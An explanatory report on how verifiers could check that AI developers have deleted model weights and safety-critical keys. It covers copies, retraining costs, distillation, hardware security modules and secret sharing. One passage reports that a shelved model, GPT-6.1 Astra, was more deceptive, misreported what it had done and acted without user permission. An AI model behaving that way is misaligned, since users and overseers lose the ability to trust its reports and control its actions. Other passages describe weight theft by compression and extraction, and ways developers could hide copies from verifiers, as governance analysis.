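# Verifying that AI developers do not keep or recover model weights and safety-critical secrets

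## What is being promised, and why it is hard to check

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's answers. Anyone who has the trained weights and enough computing power can then run the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, puts the weights of the leading open models, which anyone may download, at around 1 terabyte (TB). That is a trillion bytes, or about 500 billion numbers at two bytes each, and it fits on a portable drive.

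A developer may promise that it no longer holds a model's weights, perhaps because it withdrew the model after an accident or because its government signed an agreement that bans models of that kind. The developer could easily break this promise in private, so the other side will want a way to check it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), an Oxford report on AI treaties, calls the party that tries to show its compliance the Prover and the party that examines the evidence the Verifier. Here the developer is the Prover. The Verifier may be a government agency, an auditor or another state, and it has to allow for the possibility that the Prover is lying.

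A promise has to cover more than the finished weights. During training, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights, so that it can resume after a crash. A late checkpoint may perform almost as well as the final model, so a promise about the final file alone provides rather little assurance. The promise must also cover safety-critical secrets, which are small pieces of data that give access to the weights or can be used to switch off safeguards. Examples include decryption keys, administrator credentials, and the signing keys a company uses to approve the software its machines will run.

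### Encryption, hashes and signatures

Encryption uses a key to turn readable data into ciphertext, a string of bytes that looks random. The common cipher AES-256 uses the same 32-byte key to encrypt and decrypt data. The key has 2^256 possible values, too many for anyone to try them all. An encrypted 1 TB file is still 1 TB and anyone can copy it, but the copy is useless without the key. An inspector cannot distinguish a disk full of ciphertext from one full of random noise, and so cannot tell whether it holds a model.

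A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint, called a hash, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a hash. A developer can therefore hand over the hash of its weights without revealing the weights, and a verifier can confirm just before a wipe that the file on the disk is the one the developer named. Hashes are much less useful for finding hidden copies, because rounding every weight slightly leaves the model working much as before but gives a hash that no longer matches the verifier's list.

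The owner of a private key can use it to sign a message digitally, and anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the owner signed it and that nobody has altered it since. If a company signs the sentence "we destroyed all copies on 3 May", everyone can see who is answerable for it, which may matter in court, but the signature does not show that the sentence is true. The check is also reliable only if nobody else has the private key, since anyone who obtains it can sign in the owner's name.

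### Four claims

"We have deleted the model" can mean at least four things, and each is harder to establish than the one before it.

1. *This copy is gone.* Someone has wiped or physically destroyed one particular file, disk or memory chip.
2. *Every declared copy is gone.* The developer has listed the copies it says it has, and the first claim holds for each of them.
3. *No usable copy remains under our control.* The list was complete, and nothing that the developer could still run lies anywhere else.
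4. *We cannot rebuild the model.* The developer could not produce an equivalent model again from its data, its code or the old model's recorded outputs.

A verifier can settle the first claim by examining one object. The second also requires bookkeeping, and a lot of it if the developer is large. The third is a different kind of task, because the verifier must reach a conclusion about places nobody has told it about. The wording of the third claim also matters. "Usable" lets the developer keep an encrypted copy whose key no longer exists. "Under our control" does not cover a copy that a thief or former employee took, which the developer may not even know about. A developer that leaves a copy with a friendly firm still controls it in substance, and a careful verifier would want the text to cover that case.

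The fourth claim, that the developer cannot rebuild the model, can become false over time. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do the arithmetic) to train. He also cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needed 10,000 GPUs, a run of the same length two years later would need about 1,100 at the slow end and about three at the fast end. The range is too wide to rely on either figure, but anywhere within it, a developer that truthfully says "we cannot rebuild it" this year may be able to rebuild it before long. Nobody can erase what its staff know. A version of the claim that a verifier could test would probably say that the developer cannot rebuild the model without a certain number of chips for a certain number of months, and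 that it does not have those chips.

Different people want different claims checked. A customer usually needs the least. For example, a hospital that paid for a model fine-tuned on its patient records wants that version removed from the servers named in the contract, which is the first or second claim. After an incident, a regulator wants the faulty model out of service and unable to return, so it will ask for the second claim and serious evidence of the third. The public would also like the third, but it cannot inspect anything and has to decide whether to trust whoever did. Some people would rather the weights survived, and Anthropic has promised to preserve those of its released models.

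Treaty partners are the hardest to satisfy, since a rival that can restore a banned model within a month has given up very little. Harack and colleagues write that verification between states serves to detect violations, deter them, and let compliant states show their compliance openly. They also note that states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after solving the verification problem, which took decades, but accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought covert violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. How much proof a state demands depends on how much it thinks a hidden breach would harm it. If governments come to see a particular model as a strategic weapon, they seem likely to insist on verification first, as they did with chemical weapons.

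### Why absence is harder to show than presence

According to Harack and colleagues, a state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but no such demonstration can show that it lacks one, so it may have to supply a great deal of evidence of various kinds. For example, a state can credibly explain what a known research team does and still struggle to show that no other team exists.

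The same thing happens with weights. A verifier that doubts a developer has a certain file can pick a fresh random number and ask for the hash of that number joined to the file. The developer has to go through the whole file to answer, because nobody could have computed the hash in advance. But the test can't confirm that a developer has deleted the file. If no answer comes back, the verifier learns nothing, since a developer that still has the file can also stay silent.

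A negative can still be proved in some cases. Harack and colleagues point to proof by exhaustion, which means checking every possible case and works when there are few enough to list. Verifiers therefore start from the developer's declarations, such as a list of its storage systems. Inspectors can visit a declared disk, and they can also look for evidence that a declaration is false. If a network log shows traffic to a storage system missing from the list, the developer has to explain it. Harack and colleagues describe this parallel search for omissions as a normal part of verification, meant to deter cheating as well as detect it.

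Harack and colleagues' remaining technique relies on an input whose total quantity is known. Computing power is the main example. The more of a country's chips a verifier can account for, the less undeclared activity the rest could support. Harack and colleagues add that secret chip production would make the total wrong. For storage, nobody knows how many disks there are in the world, and a 10-gigabit network link can copy 1 TB in about 13 minutes. In a footnote on the control of data, they call it extremely difficult to demonstrate credibly that nobody has copied it.

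Counting chips may still limit what a developer can do with a hidden copy, but less than one would hope. As Barnett stresses, a model that took tens of thousands of GPUs to train can run on only a few. Even if a verifier accounted for 99.9 percent of a developer's 100,000 GPUs, the missing 100 could comfortably run the finished model, though they could not repeat the training run in any reasonable time. An inventory of chips therefore gives decent support to the fourth claim, as long as training takes so many GPUs, and rather poor support to the third.

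An honest developer has reasons to resist a thorough search, because inspectors who may look anywhere will see things that have nothing to do with the agreement. Harack and colleagues describe this tradeoff between transparency and security, and note that it applies to companies as well as states. They cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that inspections would expose how his security apparatus worked. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of a hidden copy, and a verifier that treats every refusal as proof of guilt will make mistakes. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

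### A terabyte and thirty-two bytes

So far the thing to destroy has been a large file. A decryption key poses a different problem because it is so small. A 32-byte key is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, so an employee can photograph it or copy it onto a scrap of paper. People can also memorise one, and owners of cryptocurrency commonly keep secrets of this length as lists of 24 ordinary words. A 1 TB model is far too large to memorise, and printing it in hexadecimal at 3,000 characters a page would take more than 600 million pages.

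Model weights leave traces because they are large. They occupy disks that an inspector can list, and they take time and bandwidth to move. Deleting them requires finding and wiping the copies, which may be hard, but searching is a sensible way to start. Searching does not help much with a key, because an inspector can watch a technician erase it from a server and still not know whether someone read it the previous year.

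Whether a key can be reliably destroyed depends on its history. If a device generated the key internally and never released it, nobody could have copied it, and destroying the device destroys the key. If a person could have read the key at any time, the safe assumption is that someone did, and the only remedy is to make the key worthless. This is simple for some secrets. A company can change an administrator's password, or announce that its machines will no longer accept software signed with an old key. It is harder for decryption keys, because encrypting the weights again under a new key doesn't stop the old key from opening ciphertext that somebody has already copied. Making an exposed decryption key worthless requires destroying every copy of the data it unlocks, which again means searching for terabytes of data.

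### Withholding a model is not deleting it

Companies often announce that they have shelved, paused or retired a model. Readers can learn from these words who may use the model, but not whether its weights still exist. A recent case shows how easily a reader could miss the difference.

OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, on 28 September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model fell short in tests of whether it follows human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, at times misreporting what it had or had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

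None of the company's statements in the press coverage mentions deleting the weights, and its plans suggest it won't. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI would investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model. *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra поради опасения*, an account of the same Journal story in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, says more specifically that the company would use the same base model to create future GPT-6 models. Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree, and the plan makes commercial sense because the first stage of training, which produces the base model, is long and expensive. If OpenAI deleted every copy of the September version of GPT-6.1 Astra but kept the base model, it could make something close to that version again by repeating only the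 later, cheaper stages. The second claim would then be satisfied, but the fourth would be plainly false.

The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model* describes the decision as a delay and reports that Jain spoke of keeping the model safe both in the company's own testing and in users' hands. A model that no customer can reach may still run inside the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, accounts for this by requiring safeguards for any model that reaches the Critical threshold during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had reached that threshold for cyberattack capability, as OpenAI announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping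 Prior Release* (2026) described as its most capable model for complex professional projects. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had never promised to delete anything. A government that wanted GPT-6.1 Astra deleted would have to ask for that explicitly.

### A developer with 1,004 copies

Suppose another developer promises to destroy a 1 TB model it has shelved. The weights are stored in four places: the storage beside the training cluster, the repository from which servers load the model, a backup with a commercial cloud provider, and a disk array in a second office where researchers studied the model's behaviour. Before the company shelved the model, 1,000 machines served it to staff and some trial customers. Each machine loaded all the weights into memory, spread across its GPUs, and may have left another copy on its local disk.

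That makes 1,004 copies to account for, about a petabyte, not counting the local disks or the checkpoints. To check the first claim, a verifier might watch the cloud provider wipe the backup. To check the second, it would need comparable evidence about the other three stores and all 1,000 machines, some of which the company may since have sold or reassigned. The third claim is false if one researcher took a copy home on a portable drive and the company knows where it is. To check the fourth, the verifier would have to ask about the training data, the code, the base model and the company's chips.

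If the company encrypted the four stored copies from the start, the verifier can check the history of one 32-byte key instead of searching four storage systems. Checking the key is not enough for the 1,000 machines, because each had to decrypt the weights to run the model.

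## How deleted weights can come back

A developer that has deleted a model can recover it from a copy that somebody missed or hid, or it can make an equivalent model. Copies are the more immediate worry because ordinary engineering duplicates weights at nearly every stage of a model's life, often without anyone deciding to copy them.

### Where copies arise

Barnett notes that developers typically train a frontier model with many instances of the weights on different hardware. Checkpoints saved during training add to these copies. If the developer with 1,004 copies also saved a checkpoint every day for 90 days, it would have 90 more files to account for. Each may take up well over 1 TB, because a run can resume properly only with the optimizer state, a record of how each weight has recently been changing, which often takes more space than the weights themselves.

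Some ways of auditing a training run would create more copies of the weights. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of methods for checking that a model has "unlearned" part of its data, describes proof-of-learning logs, in which a developer stores the weights at every update together with the data and the update rule. An auditor who asks for a complete log to check how the developer trained the model is therefore asking for thousands of copies of the model.

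Backups are easy to overlook because software makes them on a schedule. When a technician deletes the weights from the main repository, copies remain in last night's snapshot and perhaps on a tape in another city. The people who run the backups may not know which files contain a model.

Once a developer puts a model into service, copies of the weights spread to machines the developer does not own. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) contrasts this with training, when the weights change constantly and stay within a few closely managed clusters. To serve a model, companies copy a finished checkpoint onto many accelerators, often in rented data centres, and leave it there for long periods. The weights sit unencrypted in GPU memory throughout, because the chips need them for every answer. The developer controls the software, while the cloud operator owns the servers and the wiring between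 them. Cutting the power clears the GPU memory but not files on the local disk, which the cloud operator may already have rented to someone else.

Whether outside evaluators hold a copy of the weights depends on how they test the model. Testers who send questions through the developer's interface never receive the weights, but a government laboratory that insists on running the model on its own classified machines has a full copy. The developer can list the laboratory in its declaration but may have no power to make it delete that copy.

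Altered versions are harder to recognise. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training for a particular customer or task, shifts the weights slightly, so the resulting file has a new hash. (Some methods save only a small file of differences, which is useless without the original.) Compression changes both the hash and the file size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) reports that a model can shrink to a sixteenth of its size with little loss, as long as whoever unpacks it does some further training. The paper shows this on a small model and has only partial evidence for large ones. If the result holds for the 1 TB model in the example, a usable copy would be about 63 GB and fit on a memory card. An inspector who searches only for terabyte-sized files would miss it.

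Deleted weights can also come back through staff. Researchers copy weights to a workstation for an experiment or to a shared folder for a colleague, and some later change jobs. Unless the site limits or monitors outgoing traffic, someone could send 1 TB of weights over a 10-gigabit link in 13 minutes, or the compressed version in 50 seconds.

### Why verifiable deletion remains unsolved

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that once other states know a model exists, its owner may be unable to convince them that every copy is gone, even if that is true. Training has already spread the weights across many chips. A tamper-proof log of the whole run would help, but it would not prove that no copies remain, because someone could recover the weights by measuring the hardware while it runs, and no software log would show this. The developer might try this itself,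 and Barnett thinks it would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider.

Most protection for model weights assumes a loyal owner and an outside thief, so the owner's guards and cameras count as defences. They don't protect against a developer that wants to keep a secret copy, because the developer controls them. It also chose the machines, knows how the software lays out the weights in memory, and can take a server out of service for a month and call it maintenance. Secure hardware therefore has to withstand a much better-placed attacker than an outside thief.

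Surveillance that starts after training would also miss any weights that had already left the developer. Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, and concludes that governments would find it far easier to prevent the training than to undo it. If somebody trains such a model anyway, he wants at least monitoring of what the developer runs on its chips and continued surveillance for weights leaving.

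His argument is short and contains no experiments. The research he cites on recovering weights from hardware was presented at a 2022 smart-card conference and may not apply to a GPU cluster holding 500 billion numbers. He also sets a high standard, because he asks what would satisfy a rival state. A verifier who was present from the first day of training could at least answer the objection about earlier copies.

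*ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a cryptographic proof that a model has unlearned certain data. After a verifier accepts the proof, every later answer has to refer to a commitment to the new weights, which is a kind of sealed fingerprint. The method therefore governs which weights the developer uses, but what happens to the old ones is out of scope. The paper calls secure deletion a challenging problem in its own right that often requires trusted hardware. Such a proof could be quite useful to a regulator who wants a faulty model out of public service, but it would reassure a treaty partner much less, because the developer could run a hidden copy on a machine that never submits proofs.

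### Training the model again

Even if every copy of the weights is gone, the developer still has its data, code and records, and could run the training again.

The training data take more space than the weights but are still practical to store. Brown and colleagues put the text used to pre-train Qwen2, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 7 trillion tokens. A token is a word fragment of about four characters, so this is roughly 28 TB, which fits on a couple of large hard drives. Much text of this kind comes from the public web, so a developer that destroyed its collection could gather most of it again.

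With good enough records, a developer might even rebuild the identical model. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) tests whether replaying a recorded training run reconstructs a language model exactly, including its optimizer state. The method is meant to let a company honour a request to delete someone's data by replaying the run without it. The paper's list of what replay needs is also useful to a verifier, and it covers the configuration, the software environment, the exact version of the code and the prepared token files. If a developer keeps all of these and replay works at full scale, it could recover the deleted weights, though this would take a lot of computing. Exact replay is difficult on large clusters because small differences in the order of additions change the rounding, but a developer that only wants an equally capable model can ignore these differences.

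The final training run is also only part of the computing needed to develop a model the first time. Most of the computing AI companies buy goes into experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. A developer that has already built the model knows which experiments worked, so it can skip most of them.

Even outsiders can sometimes rebuild a model from public information. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release despite limited information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies followed within months, some using several times less computing power. Knowing that such a model was possible probably helped in both cases. A developer that has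 deleted a model also knows it is possible, and already knows what outsiders would have to work out.

### Learning from saved outputs

AI companies use "distillation" loosely to mean training one model on text generated by another. A developer that deletes a model's weights but keeps a year of its conversation logs can still train a new model on that large sample of the old model's behaviour.

Distillation may not need many logs. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025. That is roughly 16 gigabytes of text. At 1,000 tokens a second each, the 1,000 serving machines in the example would write that much in a little over an hour.

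The results depend on the size of the new model, or student. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters (another word for weights) at a time, and scores 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Its distilled versions scored as follows:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
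| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Mathematical technique transferred fairly well, but performance on the science questions transferred much less well. This fits Epoch AI's warning that distilled models tend to do worse on tasks that require a lot of stored knowledge. The students were Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already trained, so the 4 billion tokens did not create a capable model from nothing. A developer that deletes one model and keeps another would also have a trained model to start from.

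Epoch AI calls the evidence on distillation patchy and guesses that distillation cuts the computing needed to reach broadly similar ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It also repeats Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, distilled its Claude models, and says MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens that way. Brown and colleagues are less impressed by distillation, because the studies they cite, from 2023 and 2024, mostly produced student models that fell well short of the original. Those studies assumed an outsider who could only send questions. A developer can do better with its own model, because it can record the probability that the model gave to each possible next token, and a student learns more from these probabilities than from the chosen token alone.

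A verifier checking a developer's claim that it cannot rebuild a model should ask about logs and synthetic training data as well as weights. The verifier can do little about text that customers have saved.

### Reading weights through an interface

In an extraction attack, the attacker sends a model carefully chosen inputs and calculates the weights themselves from its answers. Brown and colleagues cite earlier published successes. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues recovered the exact weights of a logistic classifier, a very simple model with one weight per input. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact final layer of a much larger model, which is a small fraction of its weights.

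Neither result comes close to recovering 500 billion weights. Extraction also requires a model that is still answering queries, so the threat ends once every server running the model shuts down, including any run by a cloud partner. Extraction was never the easiest way for the developer to keep the weights, since the developer already had them.

### The falling price of a rebuild

A simple formula gives the price of retraining after some years of better algorithms and data:

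C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

C₀ is the cost of the original run, t is the number of years since then, and g is the factor by which the required computing falls each year. If the original run cost $100 million and g = 3, the cost after two years is $100 million/9, or about $11 million. If g = 6, it is $100 million/36, or about $2.8 million.

The rate of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many tests on a single scale and estimated a yearly gain that was higher than in earlier work but broadly consistent with it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 for all stages of training together, and a rate of 6 is well within its 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

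*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, gives a higher estimate. It looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and tracks the least computing any model has needed so far to reach each level of ability, which is close to what a verifier wants to know about a rebuild. That minimum falls by a factor of 16 or 60 each year, depending on how one averages the trends. The author expects a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of only about 1.6 when the data and the size of the model stay fixed.

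For the $100 million run, these rates give:

| Basis for the rate | g | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and size | 1.6 | $63 million | $39 million |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | $33 million | $11 million |
| Twice that rate | 6 | $17 million | $2.8 million |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | $10 million | $1 million |
| MIRI, expected rate | 20 | $5 million | $250,000 |
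| MIRI, highest estimate | 60 | $1.7 million | $28,000 |

These calculations leave out hardware, which also improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Including this growth lowers the two-year figures to about $6.6 million for g = 3 and $1.6 million for g = 6.

The lower rows of the table are the least reliable. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations in small training runs, they could account for less than a factor of 10, and they credit the rest of the literature with less than another factor of 10. Much of the remaining gain seems to appear only in large runs. If so, the formula increasingly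 underestimates the cost of rebuilding a model as the budget shrinks, and its figure of $28,000 for a $100 million model is probably too low. Epoch AI adds that developers may tune newer models to the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

It also suggests that much of the gain comes from better data, including text written by stronger models. Some of the savings from distillation are therefore already included in g, so a verifier who divided the cost by g and then again for distillation would count them twice.

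An older comparison gives a sense of how much efficiency can reduce training compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took about 30.84 million on more powerful chips. These figures cover only the final runs, not the experiments.

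A verifier can use the formula to estimate how long a finding will remain valid. The cost of a $100 million run falls to $1 million after about 4.2 years at g = 3, and after 2.6 years at g = 6. An agreement that relies on the developer being unable to afford to rebuild the model should set a date to check again.

### What deletion buys when others are catching up

The same trend helps everyone else. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on its combined index of test scores. *How far behind are open models?* argues that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would make it about seven or eight months. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that with each generation, open models take half as long to match the first closed model of the era.

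If a developer deletes a leading general-purpose model while others continue their work, an openly available model may match it within perhaps four to eight months. The developer would lose its lead without slowing its rivals. A state that agreed to such a deletion would be giving up a short-lived advantage, which may be acceptable in a crisis but is a weak basis for a treaty. Deleting last year's model would sacrifice even less, so an offer to do so should earn little credit.

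Deletion delays recovery for longer if everyone's training is limited too. Barnett's proposed regime would cap the computing used in any one run and restrict research that makes training cheaper, which would push g towards 1. At g = 1.2, the $100 million run would still cost about $69 million after two years. Restrictions on research are hard to enforce, as he concedes, and harder still if AI systems do the research.

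Deleting a model can also be useful for reasons unrelated to how capable other models are. If a company withdraws a model for deceiving users, deleting it has some benefit even if a rival's model is equally capable, since the rival's model may not share the fault. A model trained on data that others lack, such as unpublished pathogen experiments, might have no open equivalent for years. The data then deserve as much of the verifier's attention as the weights, because anyone who keeps the data can train another model on them.

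## Keeping secret keys where nobody can copy them

Checking one key instead of a whole set of disks only helps if nobody has ever read that key. The standard approach is to keep the key in a hardware security module (HSM), a small tamper-resistant computer, often a card in a server, that creates and uses keys internally. The server sends data to the HSM and gets back a result, such as a signature or a decrypted message, but never the key.

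### From creation to replacement

A hardware security module (HSM) generates the key from random numbers produced by a circuit inside it. Whoever sets up the device gives the key permissions that determine whether it can be used to sign or decrypt, whether it can leave the device, and which software can use it.

A rule that a key may not leave its device usually means only that the key cannot leave in readable form. Hardware security modules (HSMs) break down, so operators often keep keys outside them as encrypted files that only an HSM with the right master key can open. *End-to-End Encrypted Backups Security Assessment* (Doussot, Lacharité and Schorn, 2021) reviews the HSMs that protect WhatsApp users' chat backups and describes groups of five devices that share one master key. Staff need a set of administrator smart cards to add a device to a group. A verifier would have to account for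 every device in the group and for the cards, because a sixth device added with them could open the same files.

The reviewers also found that several WhatsApp keys had permissions that allowed plaintext export, apparently so that the HSMs could make those encrypted files. Only software signed with a particular key could use this permission, so the export ban depended on WhatsApp's control over the signing key.

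Because a verifier can't see inside a hardware security module (HSM), it relies on key attestation, a statement about a key that the device signs. At the factory, the maker gives each HSM its own private signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The HSM can then sign a list of facts about a key it holds, including the key's permissions and whether it was generated inside the device or imported. The verifier checks that signature against the device's certificate, and the certificate against the maker's published key. If the developer had made the key on a laptop and loaded it into the HSM, the list would show that it was imported, and the verifier should reject it because the laptop may still have a copy.

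The verifier has to trust whoever controls the root key at the end of this chain of signatures. *Google Cloud Key Vault Service* (Walfish, 2018) describes Google's vault for the keys to Android backups, in which a security chip called Titan serves as the HSM. Google publishes a list of the chips' public keys, signed through a chain that leads back to a root key. It stores the root key offline, and several employees must cooperate to use it. This protects fairly well against an outside hacker or one dishonest employee. But Google designed the chip, wrote its software and controls the root key, so the list would be poor evidence for someone who suspects Google. A verifier checking an AI developer should insist on an HSM from a maker with no stake in that developer, which may be difficult when the developer also designs its own chips.

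Operators periodically replace, or rotate, their keys to limit the damage if one leaks. They normally encrypt stored weights with a data key, and encrypt that key with a wrapping key held in the HSM. To rotate the wrapping key, the HSM decrypts the 32-byte data key and encrypts it again under the new wrapping key, which avoids re-encrypting a terabyte of weights. But the old wrapping key can still decrypt the old encrypted copy of the data key, so rotation gives a verifier no assurance until every HSM in the group has deleted the old wrapping key.

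Revocation means telling other machines to stop trusting a key, and it works only if they receive the update. Google numbers its key lists in sequence so that nobody can pass off an old list as the current one. WhatsApp builds the public keys of its HSMs into the app, so changing them requires an app update. For Messenger, Meta's *The HSM-based Backup Key Vault* (2026) describes sending keys over the network in a bundle that the internet company Cloudflare signs and Meta countersigns. Cloudflare also logs every bundle, so Meta would need its cooperation to introduce a fake set of HSMs this way, although Meta still writes the app that checks the signatures.

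### What an outsider still has to trust

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the device's firmware, the software built into it. Hemmel, Meltzer and colleagues (2018) at the security consultancy NCC Group had unusually close access to Google's vault for their report *Android Cloud Backup/Restore*. Over four weeks, mostly on Google's campus, they read the source code and visited one data centre. They selected two cards there, copied the firmware off the chips and found that it matched a copy they had built from the source code themselves.

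The team also found two critical flaws. One let an attacker read the chip's internal memory, which could have exposed the keys, and the other allowed unlimited guesses at a user's screen-lock code. Google fixed both during the review. Before the fix, an attestation from such a chip could have been genuine even though an attacker could read the key inside it.

Hemmel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider physical attacks on the chips or whether someone had tampered with them before delivery, and that they assumed Google's staff were not trying to mislead them. These limits are reasonable for a review meant to protect users from a rogue employee. But a treaty partner could not accept the assumption about Google's staff, because it wants to check whether they are honest.

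Anyone who can change the firmware can add a command that reveals the key. Google's chip therefore wipes its stored keys before it installs any update, which Walfish compares to destroying the hardware and replacing it. WhatsApp made updates impossible once the devices were in service. When Doussot and colleagues noted that nobody could then repair the HSMs, WhatsApp replied that it had limited its own access on purpose. Both approaches protect the key, but a flaw found after the devices are in service may remain until the company replaces the whole group of devices.

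The worst problem found in the WhatsApp review, now fixed, was outside the HSMs. A signing key was only 512 bits long, short enough to break, and attackers who broke it could have impersonated the HSMs and decrypted backups. The review did not cover the HSM maker's proprietary hardware and firmware.

### A key in nine pieces

A single HSM can fail, and a single company controls it. Splitting the key among several holders helps with both problems. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979. To split a secret number s so that any k of n holders can recover it, choose a prime number p larger than any possible secret, pick k − 1 random numbers below p, and form the polynomial

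f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

where "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Holder number i receives f(i) as a share. Any k holders can then recover the secret:

s = λ₁y₁ + λ₂y₂ + … + λₖyₖ (mod p)

Here yⱼ is the j-th participating holder's share, and λⱼ is a multiplier that depends only on the participating holders' numbers. If those numbers are x₁ to xₖ, then λⱼ is the product of xₘ / (xₘ − xⱼ) over every m ≠ j, mod p.

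Suppose the developer, an auditor and a regulator hold three shares each, and any five of the nine recover the key. With the toy values p = 97, s = 42 and f(x) = 42 + 6x + 3x² + 11x³ + 5x⁴, the shares are:

| Holder | Shares |
|---|---|
| Developer | f(1) = 67, f(2) = 40, f(3) = 13 |
| Auditor | f(4) = 61, f(5) = 88, f(6) = 21 |
| Regulator | f(7) = 4, f(8) = 10, f(9) = 35 |

For shares 1 to 5, the multipliers are 5, −10, 10, −5 and 1. The sum is 5·67 − 10·40 + 10·13 − 5·61 + 88 = −152, and adding 97 twice gives 42.

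Now the regulator destroys its three shares and the auditor destroys shares 5 and 6. Someone who collects the remaining four can work out only that s = 51 + y (mod 97), where y is the missing share 5. Since y could be any number from 0 to 96, and each gives a different s, every value of s is still possible. With a real 32-byte key, they could only guess among all 2^256 possible keys.

This arrangement works even if the developer is dishonest about its own shares, because only four shares would survive if it secretly copied all three. But the auditor and the regulator must be honest about theirs. Whoever split the key must also not have kept it, so the splitting should happen inside an HSM.

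In general, a key is lost once holders have destroyed n − k + 1 shares and every copy of them. The choice of k and n also affects who can decrypt without whom. If nine shares are divided between two sides, one side always has at least five, so here the auditor and the regulator could decrypt the weights without the developer if they had the encrypted file. A developer that objected to this could propose a 5-of-8 split, with four shares for itself and two each for the auditor and the regulator. Neither the developer alone nor the other two together could then decrypt the weights. To make the key unrecoverable whatever the developer did, the auditor and the regulator would have to destroy all four of their shares.

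If a key can be used only when every shareholder takes part, it is easy to destroy but also easy to lose by accident. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, describes how the International Association for Cryptologic Research lost a key this way in its 2025 election. Three trustees each held part of the key to the ballots, and all three were needed to decrypt them. One of them, Moti Yung, lost his part, so nobody could read the result and the association had to annul the election. For the rerun, it required only two of the three trustees. Losing one share made the key permanently unusable, though the members had only Yung's word that he had lost it. They had no reason to doubt him, but a verifier dealing with a suspected developer would want to hold some of the shares itself.

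### Using a key without assembling it

With Shamir's method alone, the holders must combine their shares to use the key, and the machine that combines them then has the whole key. Threshold cryptography avoids this by having each holder compute a partial result with its own share. Anyone can then combine the partial results into the final one.

In one common form of public-key encryption, the private key is s and the public key is gˢ, where g is a fixed, public element of a group of prime order p (a set of numbers with a special kind of multiplication). The sender picks a random r, sends gʳ along with the ciphertext, and encrypts the message under a key made from gʳˢ. To decrypt, the recipient needs (gʳ)ˢ. If the holders have shares of s, each raises gʳ to the power of its share yⱼ and publishes the result. Raising these results to the powers λⱼ and multiplying them together gives

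(gʳ)^(λ₁y₁ + λ₂y₂ + … + λₖyₖ) = (gʳ)ˢ

and s never appears on any machine. The holders can even create the key this way. Each makes a random polynomial and sends every other holder one point on it, and each adds up the points it receives. The sums are shares of a key that nobody has ever calculated.

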